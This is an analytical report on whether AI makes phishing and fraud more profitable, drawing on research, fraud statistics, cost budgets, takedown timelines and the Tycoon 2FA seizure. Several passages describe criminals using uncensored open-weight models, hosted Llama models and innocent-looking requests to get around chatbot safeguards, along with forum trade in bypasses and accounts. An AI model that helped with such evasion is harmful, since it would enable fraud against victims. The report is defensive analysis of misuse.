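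A paid criminal chatbot also has to compete with free models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Llama, and run it on their own computer. Lin, Li and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, for "uncensored" versions that lack safeguards against harmful requests. They couldn't test hundreds of thousands of models individually, so they traced how models and their training data were related, because a model derived from an uncensored one is probably uncensored too. This method identified 11,598 uncensored models, and a random check of 84 of them found no mistakes.

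Download counts are a poor measure of criminal use. Twenty-five of these models had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million, but it is a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation, and someone building an ordinary product might download it too.

On three underground forums, Lin, Li and colleagues found just 32 listings related to uncensored models, mainly concerning erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. The study shows that phishers could easily get such models, but it doesn't focus on phishing or show how many phishers use them. The researchers also found experienced forum members teaching beginners to build cheap substitutes for the paid chatbots, which must make it harder to charge for one.

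Hughes and colleagues discuss a November 2025 report by Anthropic on a cyber-espionage campaign that misused its models. The attackers used AI to coordinate widely available tools on a larger scale, but did not invent new techniques. Critics suggested that many of the attempts failed. The case involved spies, but it resembles what the researchers saw on the forums, where AI speeds up existing methods.

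Hughes and colleagues also warn that security companies have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major threat. AI companies can observe people who use their services but not those who run a downloaded model elsewhere, so their reports will tend to miss criminals who use open-weight models. AI companies can still help an investigation. OpenAI was a partner in the action against EvilTokens, though Microsoft declined to say which other companies' AI the service had used.

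### Do safeguards and account bans make a difference?

Forum posts suggest that the safeguards on mainstream chatbots hinder criminals. By late 2024, members were complaining that ways around the safeguards had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days. In 2026 they were still looking, and the methods had become more elaborate. Members also traded chatbot accounts and asked for help after bans. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and delay to hold back large-scale misuse, even though determined people can get past them.

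Hughes and colleagues point to prices as further evidence. In 2023, one forum member charged $1 for a fake nude image of a real woman. Customers would have had little reason to pay if every image generator had made such pictures on request. They suggest tracking these prices over time, since a rise could mean that safeguards are working better. The same test might work for phishing if sellers charged separately for access to AI, but services such as EvilTokens include it in a larger package.

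Safeguards are less useful when a request looks innocent. EvilTokens used AI to summarise emails, translate them and find unpaid invoices, all of which an honest accountant might ask for. Similarly, automated moderation flagged none of the friendly conversations in the romance-baiting experiment. An AI company might do better by looking at the whole account, because a customer who processes private email from hundreds of unrelated businesses is more suspicious than any single request.

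Open-weight models weaken this defence because someone who runs one privately has no account to lose. Forum members who tried them found them slower and less capable than the mainstream chatbots, and said they needed expensive equipment. Many of those complaints date from 2024 and 2025, and open-weight models have improved greatly since. Phishing also often doesn't need the best model. In the German university experiment, small models wrote the tailored emails that outperformed generic ones.

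However, criminals who use open-weight models can still be cut off if the models run on another company's servers. According to Cisco Talos, EvilTokens' Llama models ran on the servers of Groq, a company that rents out access to AI. Such a company can close a criminal's account, just as OpenAI can, although the criminal can then look for another host or buy equipment to run the model.

The cost of getting around safeguards also falls more heavily on lone operators than on phishing services. If it took $2,000 worth of work a month, that would wipe out the whole profit of the invented campaign from the profit equation, so a lone operator wouldn't bother. A phishing service with 1,000 customers could cover the same cost by charging each of them $2 more a month. Safeguards may therefore do most to stop people who want to use AI on their own, which would fit the frustration on the forums. Those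 people can still buy a service that already gets around the safeguards, as EvilTokens' customers did. Banning a service's account can affect many more criminals than banning an individual's, because all the service's customers lose the AI at once, at least until the developer finds a replacement.

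## How much cheaper does the whole operation become, and do fraud figures show it?

If a task makes up a share s of an operator's total cost, and AI cuts the cost of that task by a fraction f after paying for the AI, the total falls by a fraction s × f. For example, if writing is 1% of the total cost, software that writes for free lowers the total by 1%. Savings on several tasks add up.

Criminals don't publish their accounts, so the two budgets below combine a few real figures with guesses. "Measured" marks a finding from independent research, "interested party" marks a figure from a company that sells security or tracing products, and "assumed" marks a guess. The fractions of each cost that AI could remove are all assumed.

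### A text-message campaign for card details

The first budget covers 100,000 texts. As in the earlier profit example, the operator cashes out 20 thefts at $250 each and takes in $5,000, but this budget lists cash-out on a separate line.

The kit price comes from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. In a chapter of its crime report that Asia Times republished, the company says the Lighthouse phishing service received over 7,000 deposits worth more than $1.5 million in three years, or about $214 per deposit. The contact list price comes from Guardio.

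| Cost | Amount (range) | Basis | AI removes | Largest total saving across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and translation | $20 ($5–$100) | assumed | 50–100% | 24% to 26% |
| Kit | $200 ($50–$500) | interested party | 0–50% | 24% to 27% |
| Contact list | $200 ($50–$500) | interested party | 0% | 26% to 23% |
| Web addresses and hosting | $300 ($100–$1,000) | assumed | 0% | 26% to 21% |
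| Phones and accounts for sending | $1,000 ($250–$3,000) | assumed | 0% | 31% to 16% |
| Staff on hand for one-time codes | $1,000 ($250–$3,000) | assumed | 0–80% | 11% to 44% |
| Cash-out | $1,000 ($250–$3,000) | assumed | 0% | 31% to 16% |

The total is $3,720, of which AI saves between $10 (0.3%) and $920 (25%) on writing. The last column shows how that 25% changes when one amount moves from the bottom of its range to the top.

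Of the $920, $800 comes from assuming that one person with AI can do the work of five who wait for one-time codes. Without that assumption, the largest saving is about 3%. Even a fivefold error in the cost of writing would barely change the result. The labour saving may also have little to do with generative AI, because ordinary software might be able to enter a code into a phone before it expires.

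Lighthouse's income gives a rough idea of the kit's share of the takings. Google alleges that the toll fraud took $1 billion over three years, and Chainalysis traced $1.5 million to Lighthouse, which is about 0.15% of that. The $1 billion may be too high, since it works out at about $1,000 for each of the million alleged victims, and Merrill put the takings at $100 to $500 per card. But even if the true total were a tenth as large, the kits would have cost only 1.5% of it, so free kits would barely change this business.

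### A long investment fraud

The second budget is for one month in a scam compound, using the division in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues mapped.

The division is assumed to take in $1.5 million a month. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 61,559 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about cryptocurrency investment fraud, with losses of $7.2 billion. That is an average of about $117,000 per complaint, at which the division would need 13 victims a month.

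| Cost | Amount (range) | Basis | AI removes | Largest total saving across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 chat workers | $130,000, or $500 each ($200–$1,500) | headcount measured, cost assumed | 10–80% | 28% to 51% |
| 40 specialists, managers and others | $80,000, or $2,000 each ($1,000–$5,000) | headcount measured, cost assumed | 0–20% | 37% to 33% |
| Buildings, guards and protection | $100,000 ($50,000–$200,000) | assumed | 0–50% | 34% to 38% |
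| Contact lists, accounts and fake sites | $40,000 ($20,000–$100,000) | assumed | 0–25% | 36% to 35% |
| Laundering | $150,000, or 10% of takings (5%–30%) | assumed | 0% | 42% to 23% |

This time the total cost is $500,000, and AI saves between 3% and 36% of it. The 36% figure includes saving half the cost of the buildings and guards, because a smaller workforce would need less of both.

Chat workers are 87% of the staff but only 26% of spending in this budget, so removing 80% of their work saves about a fifth of the total. If the division paid each of them $1,500 a month, AI could save about half the total.

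The laundering fee matters nearly as much. If it were 30% of takings, it would be by far the largest cost, and the most AI could save would drop to 23%.

### More victims are worth more than cheaper text

Changes in revenue can affect profit much more than changes in costs. In the text-message budget, each theft brings in $250 and costs $50 in labour and $50 in cashing out, leaving $150 in profit. Getting the messages written for free saves $20 over the whole campaign, while a lure that produced one extra theft would add more than seven times that amount to profit.

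A gang running toll scams that sends everyone the same text may gain nothing from AI, since AI raised clicks in the German university experiment only when it tailored the messages.

At the compound, the revenue from extra victims outweighs the labour savings even more. An average victim brings in about $105,000 after the laundering fee, so two more victims a month would bring in more than the $180,000 that AI could save at most. If AI chat keeps a few more people talking until a specialist takes over, it pays for itself even where labour is almost free. But a clumsy chatbot that lost two victims a month would cancel the saving.

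### What happens when rivals get the same tools?

All this assumes that only one group uses AI. If everyone could make the largest saving, the text-message campaign's profit would rise from $1,280 to $2,200, and more people would want to run one. As in Herley and Florêncio's model of overfishing, the newcomers would compete for the same victims and make them warier. If each operator's successful thefts fell by about a quarter, their profit would return to $1,280.

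Newcomers also need bank accounts that can receive stolen money. These are harder to supply than software, which is easy to copy, because each account needs a real or convincingly forged owner and banks keep closing them. If demand for accounts grows faster than supply, their price rises. In the example, an increase in cash-out costs from $1,000 to $1,920 would cancel the saving from AI, and that money would go to the account suppliers.

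One successful gang has already overcome this bottleneck. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the industry association the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), describes Scripted Sparrow, which poses as an executive coaching firm and sends companies fake invoices. The security firm Fortra calls it the dominant group in business email compromise. It has a vast network of accounts for receiving stolen money, mostly at American banks. A newcomer with the same AI but no such accounts couldn't copy that business.

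If entry works this way, the price of cash-out accounts should rise relative to the price of kits. Tracking both prices over time would test AI's effect better than counting phishing sites, but the prices in sellers' adverts are too scattered for that.

Some evidence is consistent with phishing becoming cheaper to start. APWG counted 941 imitated brands in the second quarter of 2026, and criminals attacked half of them five times or fewer. The company Crane Authentication also saw many organisations become targets for the first time. Making a page that imitates a small regional company must be cheap if it is worth doing for five attacks. AI could explain the low cost, but so could a tool like LogoKit, which builds pages from live screenshots.

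### Do the phishing counts show a change?

The main counts of phishing moved in different directions in 2026. APWG's count rose, but Microsoft detected fewer phishing emails each quarter. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which gathers reports of phishing addresses from several feeds, also shows a fall.

| Source | What it counts | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
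| APWG | phishing sites | 971,181 (January–March) | 1,069,681 (April–June) | +10% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | reports | 1,861,264 (November–January) | 1,536,540 (February–April) | −17% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | attacks | 1,206,064 (November–January) | 1,028,332 (February–April) | −15% |
| Microsoft | phishing emails detected | 8.3 billion (January–March) | 7.6 billion (April–June) | −8% |

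The next edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* reports 7.3 billion for July to September, another fall of 4%. Nearly 3 billion came in September, 41% more than in August.

Different dates explain part of the disagreement. The Cybercrime Information Center's later period ends in April, and APWG's rise happened in June. APWG counted 317,940 sites in May and 425,808 in June. If June had matched May, the second quarter's total would have been slightly below the first's. June was the highest month since April 2023, when APWG counted 597,789 sites. That peak came only five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the count has not returned to that level in the three years since, even though AI has become much better.

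The sources also count different things. APWG counts a phishing site as one attack, even if it has thousands of addresses and millions of emails lead to it. Criminals can change one of these numbers without changing the others. If AI made lures twice as persuasive and operators sent half as many, Microsoft's count would halve while thefts stayed the same. If software created a new site for every few victims, APWG's count would rise sharply.

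Total phishing can fall while one method grows. The Cybercrime Information Center found 28,484 more domains that criminals had registered for phishing, although the total number of phishing domains fell by 134,848. The number of other phishing domains, which presumably include many hacked websites, therefore fell by more than half. That could mean criminals now prefer to buy their own domains, or that the feeds missed more of the hacked sites.

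Better email filtering can also make phishing look rarer than it is. The number of phishing email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in early 2026, then rose to 83,951. APWG explains that some email systems stop users from forwarding phishing messages to it because the systems treat the forwarded copy as an attack.

A few large senders can also change a total substantially. Microsoft saw nearly 9 million attempts at business email compromise in April 2026, more than twice as many as in any other month in over a year, and attributes the surge to a few campaigns. The count fell back to 3.4 million in May. Fortra saw 88% more requests for wire transfers in the second quarter than in the first, and much of that increase came from one sender, Scripted Sparrow.

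The two companies' findings on fake invoices appear to contradict each other, but the companies collected and sorted their data differently. Scripted Sparrow's invoices drove the increase Fortra reported, while Microsoft saw requests for invoice payments fall by 67% in May and another 77% in June. Fortra examined thousands of attacks and sorted them by how the criminals wanted to be paid, whereas Microsoft counted millions and sorted them by what the first message asked for, so a gang could be prominent in one dataset and barely show up in the other.

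None of these sources records whether a criminal used AI. That would be hard to determine, since a good AI-written email looks like a good human-written one.

### Do the losses show one?

Losses should be a better guide than counts, because emails that nobody believes don't add to losses. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024.

Reported losses were already growing before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. In dollars, though, the two largest increases came in 2024 and 2025, at more than $4 billion each. AI could have contributed to these losses, but the totals show no obvious change in trend.

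Reported investment losses among people aged 60 and over are harder to dismiss. They rose by 48% in 2024 and by 92% in 2025, to $3.5 billion. If AI is making long frauds more productive, the effect should appear in these losses. But the same group's complaints about phishing and spoofing rose seventeenfold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, far more than any other count of phishing. Some of that rise must come from changes in who reports or how the FBI sorts complaints, and such changes may also affect the investment figures.

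Complaints also miss much of the harm. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* notes that the totals include only what victims submit, and that an unknown number of victims report nothing.

The FBI's category for phishing and spoofing is a poor measure of what phishing costs. It contains 19% of all complaints but only $216 million in losses, 1% of the total. When a stolen password leads to a fraudulent company payment, the loss may appear under business email compromise, which cost $3 billion. Investment fraud cost even more, at $8.6 billion. The largest losses are in frauds that depend on conversation. Judging by the compound budget, AI could save more on these than it does on a mass text.

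Cheaper conversations should also make it worthwhile to pursue victims with less money to steal. The two available averages moved in opposite directions. Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. Chainalysis found that the average payment to cryptocurrency scams rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Both could be right, since a victim often makes several payments and Chainalysis covers many more kinds of scam. Neither average is much evidence about AI until someone breaks the figures down by type of fraud.

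### What does the FBI's AI label measure?

The FBI's 2025 report was its first to include a section on AI (CU Times, *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025*, 2026). The FBI counted 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and $893 million in losses, or 4% of the total. There is no comparable figure for earlier years.

That 4% is probably too low, because the label depends on what victims report and most can't tell whether software wrote a message. The FBI says many investment fraud victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. But the label also doesn't show that AI caused the loss, since a fraud might have succeeded without it.

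Complaints labeled as involving AI had an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the gap arises because so many AI-labeled complaints concern investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI. The gap is smaller within each complaint type.

| Type of fraud | AI-labelled complaints | Average loss with the label | Average loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
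| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Technical support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $12,800 | $1,100 |

AI-labelled losses were 24% larger in investment fraud but about a quarter smaller in romance and technical support fraud. The big gap in business email compromise comes from only 135 complaints, so a few very large thefts could account for it. For phishing, people who lost a lot may have written longer complaints and so been more likely to mention AI.

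### Do scams that buy AI make more money?

Chainalysis reports a much larger difference between scams that sent cryptocurrency to Chinese AI vendors and scams that did not. Burns Koven (2026) presented the company's comparison to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. The vendors, often on Telegram, sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

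Scams linked to an AI vendor took an average of $3.2 million each, 4.5 times the $719,000 average for other scams. Their median daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518 for the others, and they received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. Burns Koven concludes that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive.

Chainalysis compared different operations, not the same operation before and after it bought AI, and the ones that bought AI may have been bigger to begin with. Its figures therefore don't show the same operation reaching more people, which is how The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes them.

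Even if AI had no effect on how much a scam takes, differences in who buys it could produce almost exactly the gap Chainalysis found. Suppose small scams take $500,000 and large ones take $5 million. If 60% of AI buyers run large scams and only 5% of other scammers do, the buyers average $3.2 million and the others average $725,000.

Large operations are likely to be among the buyers because they have more money to spend on tools and make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot one that went to an AI vendor. The daily figures also seem to reflect a difference in the size of the operations. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI buyers and $133 for the others. This calculation is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the buyers received many more payments of about the same size.

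Burns Koven also reports that scams that used phishing kits took 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. A kit that costs a few hundred dollars can't plausibly multiply a scammer's income by 688, because its seller would then charge far more. It's much more likely that already-big operations buy kits. If so, the same explanation could easily account for a factor of 4.5.

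The comparison could also understate AI's effect. Chainalysis can see only cryptocurrency payments, so it counts a scammer who pays for ChatGPT with a bank card as having no link to AI. All 34 compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT daily. Many scams in the "no link" group therefore probably use AI too, so the comparison is closer to one between buyers of specialised tools and other scammers.

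Chainalysis may already have the data for a better test, because a blockchain records the date of every payment. The company could compare each scam's revenue in the months before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, then check whether revenue rose more than at scams of the same size, type and age that hadn't yet paid one. If the buyers were already growing faster before they paid, AI would explain less of the difference.

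## How much do message filters and site removal achieve?

A phishing page can make money only until somebody blocks it or takes it offline. Message filters are meant to stop the lure from arriving, browsers warn people who click on it, and site removal takes the page or domain offline. All three depend on recognising the fraud quickly, which could become harder if AI makes every message and page look different.

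### The first 21 hours

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a detailed timeline of phishing attacks from before ChatGPT. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's website, and some send the victim there afterwards, so a visit to one of these pages leaves a trace in the company's logs. The researchers matched one large financial company's logs from October 2018 to September 2019 with lists of known phishing addresses. They could see about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated the company.

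The company recognised many of the visitors as customers because their browsers had visited its real site before. The timeline includes only the recognised customers whose accounts an attacker later entered or used for fraud.

The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Defenders detected it after 8 hours and 44 minutes, when about 63% of the victims had already visited the site. The rest came over the next 12 hours and 26 minutes. Public reports were too slow to help much, since the first report came an average of 9.6 hours after a campaign's first email.

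The major browsers check each address against a list of known phishing pages, so they can warn people about a page once defenders have detected it. Against people whose browsers had this protection, attacks were 72% as effective an hour after detection as they were before it, 44% as effective after two hours, and less than 10% as effective by the seventh hour. But if the later victims arrived at an even rate, about 84% of all victims had visited before the warnings reached full strength.

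Of the recognised customers who visited a phishing page, 7.4% had a fraudulent transaction, on average five days after the visit. The researchers consider this a minimum because they couldn't follow the other visitors, though a few of the defrauded customers may have lost their passwords some other way.

The largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the recognised customers' visits, so preventing all the other attacks would have prevented only 11% of the visits. The biggest campaign ran for 259 days on one hacked website, where defenders reported 41 different addresses. Another campaign drew a third as many visits in a single day. Removing a page a few hours sooner could have stopped much of the one-day campaign but would have made almost no difference to the long one, because stopping it required cutting off the attackers' access to the whole website.

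### What are a few hours worth?

The timeline allows an estimate of what faster removal would save. If victims arrive at a constant rate before detection and at a slower constant rate afterwards, 7.2% of all victims arrive in each hour before detection and 3.0% in each hour after it.

| When the site goes offline | Share of victims spared |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after detection | 19% |
| 2 hours after detection | 31% |
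| at detection | 37% |
| 2 hours before detection | 52% |
| 6 hours before detection | 80% |

Removing the site two hours after detection instead of six spares another 12% of the victims. Removing it four hours earlier still, two hours before it would usually be detected, spares a further fifth. Finding a site an hour sooner therefore spares more than twice as many victims as removing it an hour faster once it is found.

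These savings are in addition to the effect of browser warnings, which were already active when the researchers measured the visits. But the table's figures are calculated as if nobody who misses the first page reaches a replacement.

Faster removal can cut profits sharply. The invented campaign from the profit equation takes in $5,000 from its victims and makes $2,000 in profit. If it lost 37% of its victims, its takings would fall to about $3,140 and its labour costs would fall from $1,000 to about $630, leaving about a quarter of the original profit, or $510. However, a replacement page that won those victims back would be worth almost $1,500 to the operator, far more than a new web address usually costs.

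### Why removal didn't end phishing

Replacement of removed sites was already a problem in 2007. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) followed 1,695 ordinary phishing sites over eight weeks, checking each one twice an hour. Half were gone within 20 hours of the first report, but the average lifetime was 62 hours because a few lasted for weeks.

Some of the hacked websites published their visitor statistics, which let Moore and Clayton count how many people reached the "thank you" page after filling in the form. In a separate sample of 414 submissions, about half were obvious fakes, many of them insults aimed at the phisher. After allowing for fake submissions, they estimated that 18 people fell victim to a site if defenders removed it within a day, and another eight for each further day it stayed up.

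At the average lifetime, that comes to about 30 victims per site. Removing every site after one day would have prevented 40% of the thefts. But the researchers estimated there were about 9,300 bank phishing sites a year, so roughly 168,000 people would still have given away their details.

One group, the rock-phish gang, accounted for about half of all reports and built its business to survive removals. Its domains pointed to a pool of hacked computers. When defenders cleaned up one computer, the domains switched to another, and the gang added new computers at about the rate it lost them. It also bought new domains while its old ones still worked, perhaps because spam filters had started blocking them. The gang's domains lasted 95 hours on average.

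Site removal thus reduced the number of victims and forced phishers to keep buying or stealing replacement sites, but it did not make phishing unprofitable. AI can lower the cost of a replacement page, but that cost was already small in 2007, when one server could hold copies of up to 20 banks' websites.

### How long do sites last now?

Recent measurements of removal times range from about an hour to four months, mainly because researchers measure between different events. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains that criminals registered themselves, reported 768 phishing domains to registrars, the companies that sell domain names. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured the time from a phishing domain's detection to the end of its registration. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) studied 5,854 domains from scam texts that British phone users forwarded to 7726, a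 spam-reporting number.

| Study | What it timed | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton | ordinary site, from first report to removal | median 20 hours, average 62 hours |
| Oest and colleagues | one attack, from first victim to last | average 21 hours |
| Oest and colleagues | all attacks on one domain, from first victim to last | average 13.6 days |
| *INFERMAL* | domains reported to registrars | average 70 minutes |
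| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | from detection to the end of registration | average 11.5 days |
| *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* | domains in British scam texts | median 118 days |

The 11.5 days probably overstate how long victims were at risk, because a registrar can switch a domain off without ending its registration, and a hosting company may already have removed the page. Scammers often register the same name again and keep using it, which explains the 118 days.

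*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that phishing domains often last less than 24 hours, but this measurement comes from a 2020 paper by Oest and colleagues.

The 70-minute removal time in *INFERMAL* may be a smaller improvement since 2007 than it appears. On the earlier timeline, removal after 70 minutes would spare about 92% of victims if the clock started with the first victim, but only 34% if it started at detection. Detection seems more likely for the reported domains, because somebody has to find a domain before reporting it. The researchers' reports made no visible difference, since domains they did not report lasted 61 minutes on average. Registrars may already have been getting the same information from other sources.

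If detection is the slow part, defenders could gain time by using one known phishing page to find the rest of a campaign. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system of software agents that does this in about a minute per address. In the median campaign, the system found all the addresses the researchers already knew about. It also identified campaigns about eight days before a human analyst confirmed them.

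Those eight days can't be the time saved in an ordinary attack, which lasts 21 hours. The system should help most against long campaigns that keep moving to new addresses, which accounted for most of the victims in 2019. But it could also block harmless sites. It found 77,391 new addresses, and at least one of 90 security tools later flagged 80.5% of them. A flag from a single tool is weak evidence, and no tool had flagged the remaining 15,000 or so. Some of those may have been phishing sites that evaded scanners, but others may have been harmless.

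Some attacks give defenders little or nothing to remove. In device code phishing, the victim signs in on Microsoft's real site, so defenders can remove only the pages that lead there. The automated business email compromise campaign of June 2026 used no website, and it lasted less time than the public typically took to first report a phishing campaign in 2019.

### What can a filter still recognise?

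AI changes the wording of a message more than any other part. Filters can look for bad grammar, phrases from known scams and many copies of the same text, but a language model can write fluently and give every recipient a different version.

AI wrote most of the emails in the German university experiment, and the spam filter flagged almost none of the emails overall, but AI's writing may not be the reason. The researchers didn't report separate filter results for the human-written emails, and their sending accounts presumably had no history of fraud. A better test would send the same lures from the same accounts before and after an AI rewrote them.

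Wording was also a weak signal before AI. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise in the first quarter of 2026 and says most were generic, low-effort messages. An email that asks whether someone is at their desk contains no mistakes or suspicious phrases, and real colleagues send it too. Language wasn't a great obstacle for phishers either. Five of the 20 largest campaigns in Oest and colleagues' data automatically translated their pages based on the visitor's location, and one of the kits offered 14 languages in 2019.

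Page designs have the same problem, since AI or a live screenshot can make each page look different. But phishing pages still differ from genuine ones in ways unrelated to their text. *PhiShark2026* (2026) found that a typical phishing page loads 181 kilobytes and runs three scripts, compared with 692 kilobytes and 11 scripts for a genuine page. A fake login form with no working site behind it doesn't need all the advertising and tracking code of a real website.

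A page's being minimal is too weak a signal to use alone. Outside free hosting services, 33.3% of phishing pages met the study's definition of a minimal page, but so did 12.9% of genuine ones. If one page in 1,000 were phishing, a filter that blocked every minimal page would block almost 390 genuine pages for each phishing page it caught. The signal could still help a filter assess pages that are also on new domains or contain code from known kits. Ousat and colleagues found that kits share a lot of code.

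The filter has to reach the page to use any of these signals. Only 4% of the emails that Oest and colleagues matched to phishing pages linked directly to those pages, and the rest went through at least one redirect. Many pages also block security scanners with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Microsoft saw this tactic increase again in the third quarter of 2026 after several months of decline.

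AI can help criminals disguise code as well as text. Microsoft reports that it detected and blocked a phishing campaign that had probably used AI-generated code to hide its payload. This kind of disguise therefore doesn't always work, but we can't tell from one blocked campaign how many others got through.

Better writing doesn't help a message pass sender authentication. The owner of a domain can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its email and tell other companies to reject messages that fail the check. According to Microsoft, attackers can still send emails that seem to come from a company's own domain if the company routes its mail in a complicated way and hasn't enforced strict settings. Strict settings and correctly configured connections to outside services prevent this.

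Authentication confirms only that a message came from the domain it names. The criminals who robbed H2-Pharma used an address with one extra letter, and a domain like that can pass the check because the criminals own it. A message from a hacked mailbox can pass too. Lookalike domains are often new, which filters can use as another clue, but some scam domains last long enough to stop looking new.

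Better text also does little to disguise how a campaign sends its messages. A burst of emails from one bulk-email service, as in the June 2026 campaign, stands out whatever the wording. Spreading the messages over several days and many accounts would make them less conspicuous, but it would cost more and give defenders time to react.

There is little public data on how much filters catch overall. Microsoft (2026) reports that its filter missed 59% fewer serious threats than its closest competitor between February and April. Microsoft sells the filter, and the comparison doesn't show what share of attacks either product stopped. Microsoft also reports that in an earlier round of its tests, adding another company's filter to its own improved the filtering of malicious messages by only 0.24% on average. That could mean there was little left to catch, or that both filters missed the same messages.

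Filters can also remove messages that have already arrived, which is useful because people open old emails. In the 2019 data, victims' visits began to outpace new phishing emails again one day after detection. Microsoft found that its automatic clean-up removed 70.8% of the malicious messages taken out of inboxes, and other companies' products removed the rest. These shares don't show how many people had clicked before the messages were removed.

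### Why are texts and calls harder to filter?

A text message gives a filter much less to examine than an email. It may contain one sentence and a link, and it has no sender domain to authenticate in the same way. The toll gangs also use iMessage, which Apple encrypts between devices, so a phone company can't read the words or check the link. Filtering then depends on software on the phone and on what the messaging company can see of an account's behavior. A gang that sends only a few dozen messages at a time looks less unusual than one that sends thousands.

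Effective filtering would hurt text fraud more than email fraud, because scammers pay more to send a text and lose that money when it is blocked. For now, defenders rely heavily on people to report scam texts. The British reports have identified thousands of domains, but many had already been around for months. The median lifetime was 123 days for government-themed scam domains and 113 days for delivery-themed ones, according to *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*.

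Old reports are also poor material for testing new filters. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* reports that nearly all of 50 websites taken from collections of scam and spam texts were harmless when checked. A filter that examines the page behind a link would learn from these examples to associate harmless pages with scams and spam. In rare cases, a domain was registered several years after the original collection, probably because different versions of a collection combine messages from different periods.

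Until somebody answers a phone call, a filter can assess only the number and the pattern of calls. If the victim makes the call, as with the fake security alerts that ATHR sends, a filter for incoming calls has nothing to block. Those alerts contain no link, so the usual checks on web addresses don't help either.

Criminals don't need AI to avoid simple rules for calls and chats. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft saw attackers on Teams increasingly use ordinary personal names instead of posing openly as a help desk. A rule that flags accounts called "IT Support" would miss them.

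### When organisations overrule their own filters

Malicious messages sometimes get through even when a filter recognises them. In its report on the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft warns about security overrides, which are exceptions that let chosen messages bypass a filter. From July to September, Microsoft detected about 129 million malicious messages that falsely used the real domains of well-known business services, most often DocuSign, which people use to sign documents online. Many of these messages reached inboxes because an organisation or user had set up an exception, even though they had failed authentication and Microsoft had identified them as malicious.

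Touil (2026), in *Microsoft: Exceptions Let Spoofed Email Past Failed Checks*, reports that such exceptions applied to 63% of spoofed business-service emails in September. Microsoft had been seeing 41 million to 46 million of these emails a month, so the exceptions would have applied to roughly 26 million to 29 million, though other protections may have stopped some of them. All spoofed business-service emails together equaled less than 2% of the phishing emails Microsoft detected that quarter.

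When a filter blocks a real contract or invoice, people complain immediately, so an administrator may make an exception for everything that claims to come from DocuSign. That exception also lets in messages from anyone who fakes DocuSign's address. A narrower exception would accept only messages that also pass authentication.

In the invented campaign, a filter that cut the delivered share from 40% to 20% would eliminate the operator's $2,000 profit, because takings would halve while the cost of the kit and of sending stayed the same. Exceptions that let the blocked messages through would restore that profit. By comparison, free writing and translation would save the operator about $20.

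## What happens when a phishing service is shut down?

When one phishing page is removed, its operator loses a web address. A service shutdown uses seizures, lawsuits or arrests to target the platform behind thousands of pages. It can do much more damage, unless the criminals simply move to another tool, channel or target, which is called displacement.

The best-documented recent case is Tycoon 2FA, the relay phishing service. On 4 March 2026, Microsoft used a US court order to seize 330 domains that hosted its control panels and fake sign-in pages. Police in six European countries seized other infrastructure, and Cloudflare took down parts outside the jurisdiction of US courts. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* names the main developer, who the company believes is in Pakistan, but CrowdStrike knew of no action against any individual when it reviewed the operation.

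Microsoft says Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts it blocked in mid-2025, including more than 30 million emails in one month. That percentage must refer to a narrow category of phishing, because 30 million is only about 1% of the 2.6 to 2.9 billion phishing emails Microsoft was detecting each month in early 2026. Total phishing counts are therefore too coarse to show whether the seizure worked.

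### Did Tycoon 2FA recover?

Tycoon 2FA was working again within a day or two of being shut down, but it never regained its former size. Four companies tracked it and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

| Source | What it counted | Before the seizure | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | break-ins at its customers | early 2026 level | 25% of that for two days, then back | no later figure |
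| Okta | attempts against Microsoft customers who sign in through Okta | 11,199 in July 2025, 885 in the last month | 1,470 in the rest of March | 631 in April |
| Barracuda | attacks it detected | about 9 million a month | just over 2 million a month | no later figure |
| Microsoft | emails linked to the service | 15.1 million a month in late 2025, 8.9 million in February | 7.6 million in March | 1.2 million in June, 21,000 in July |

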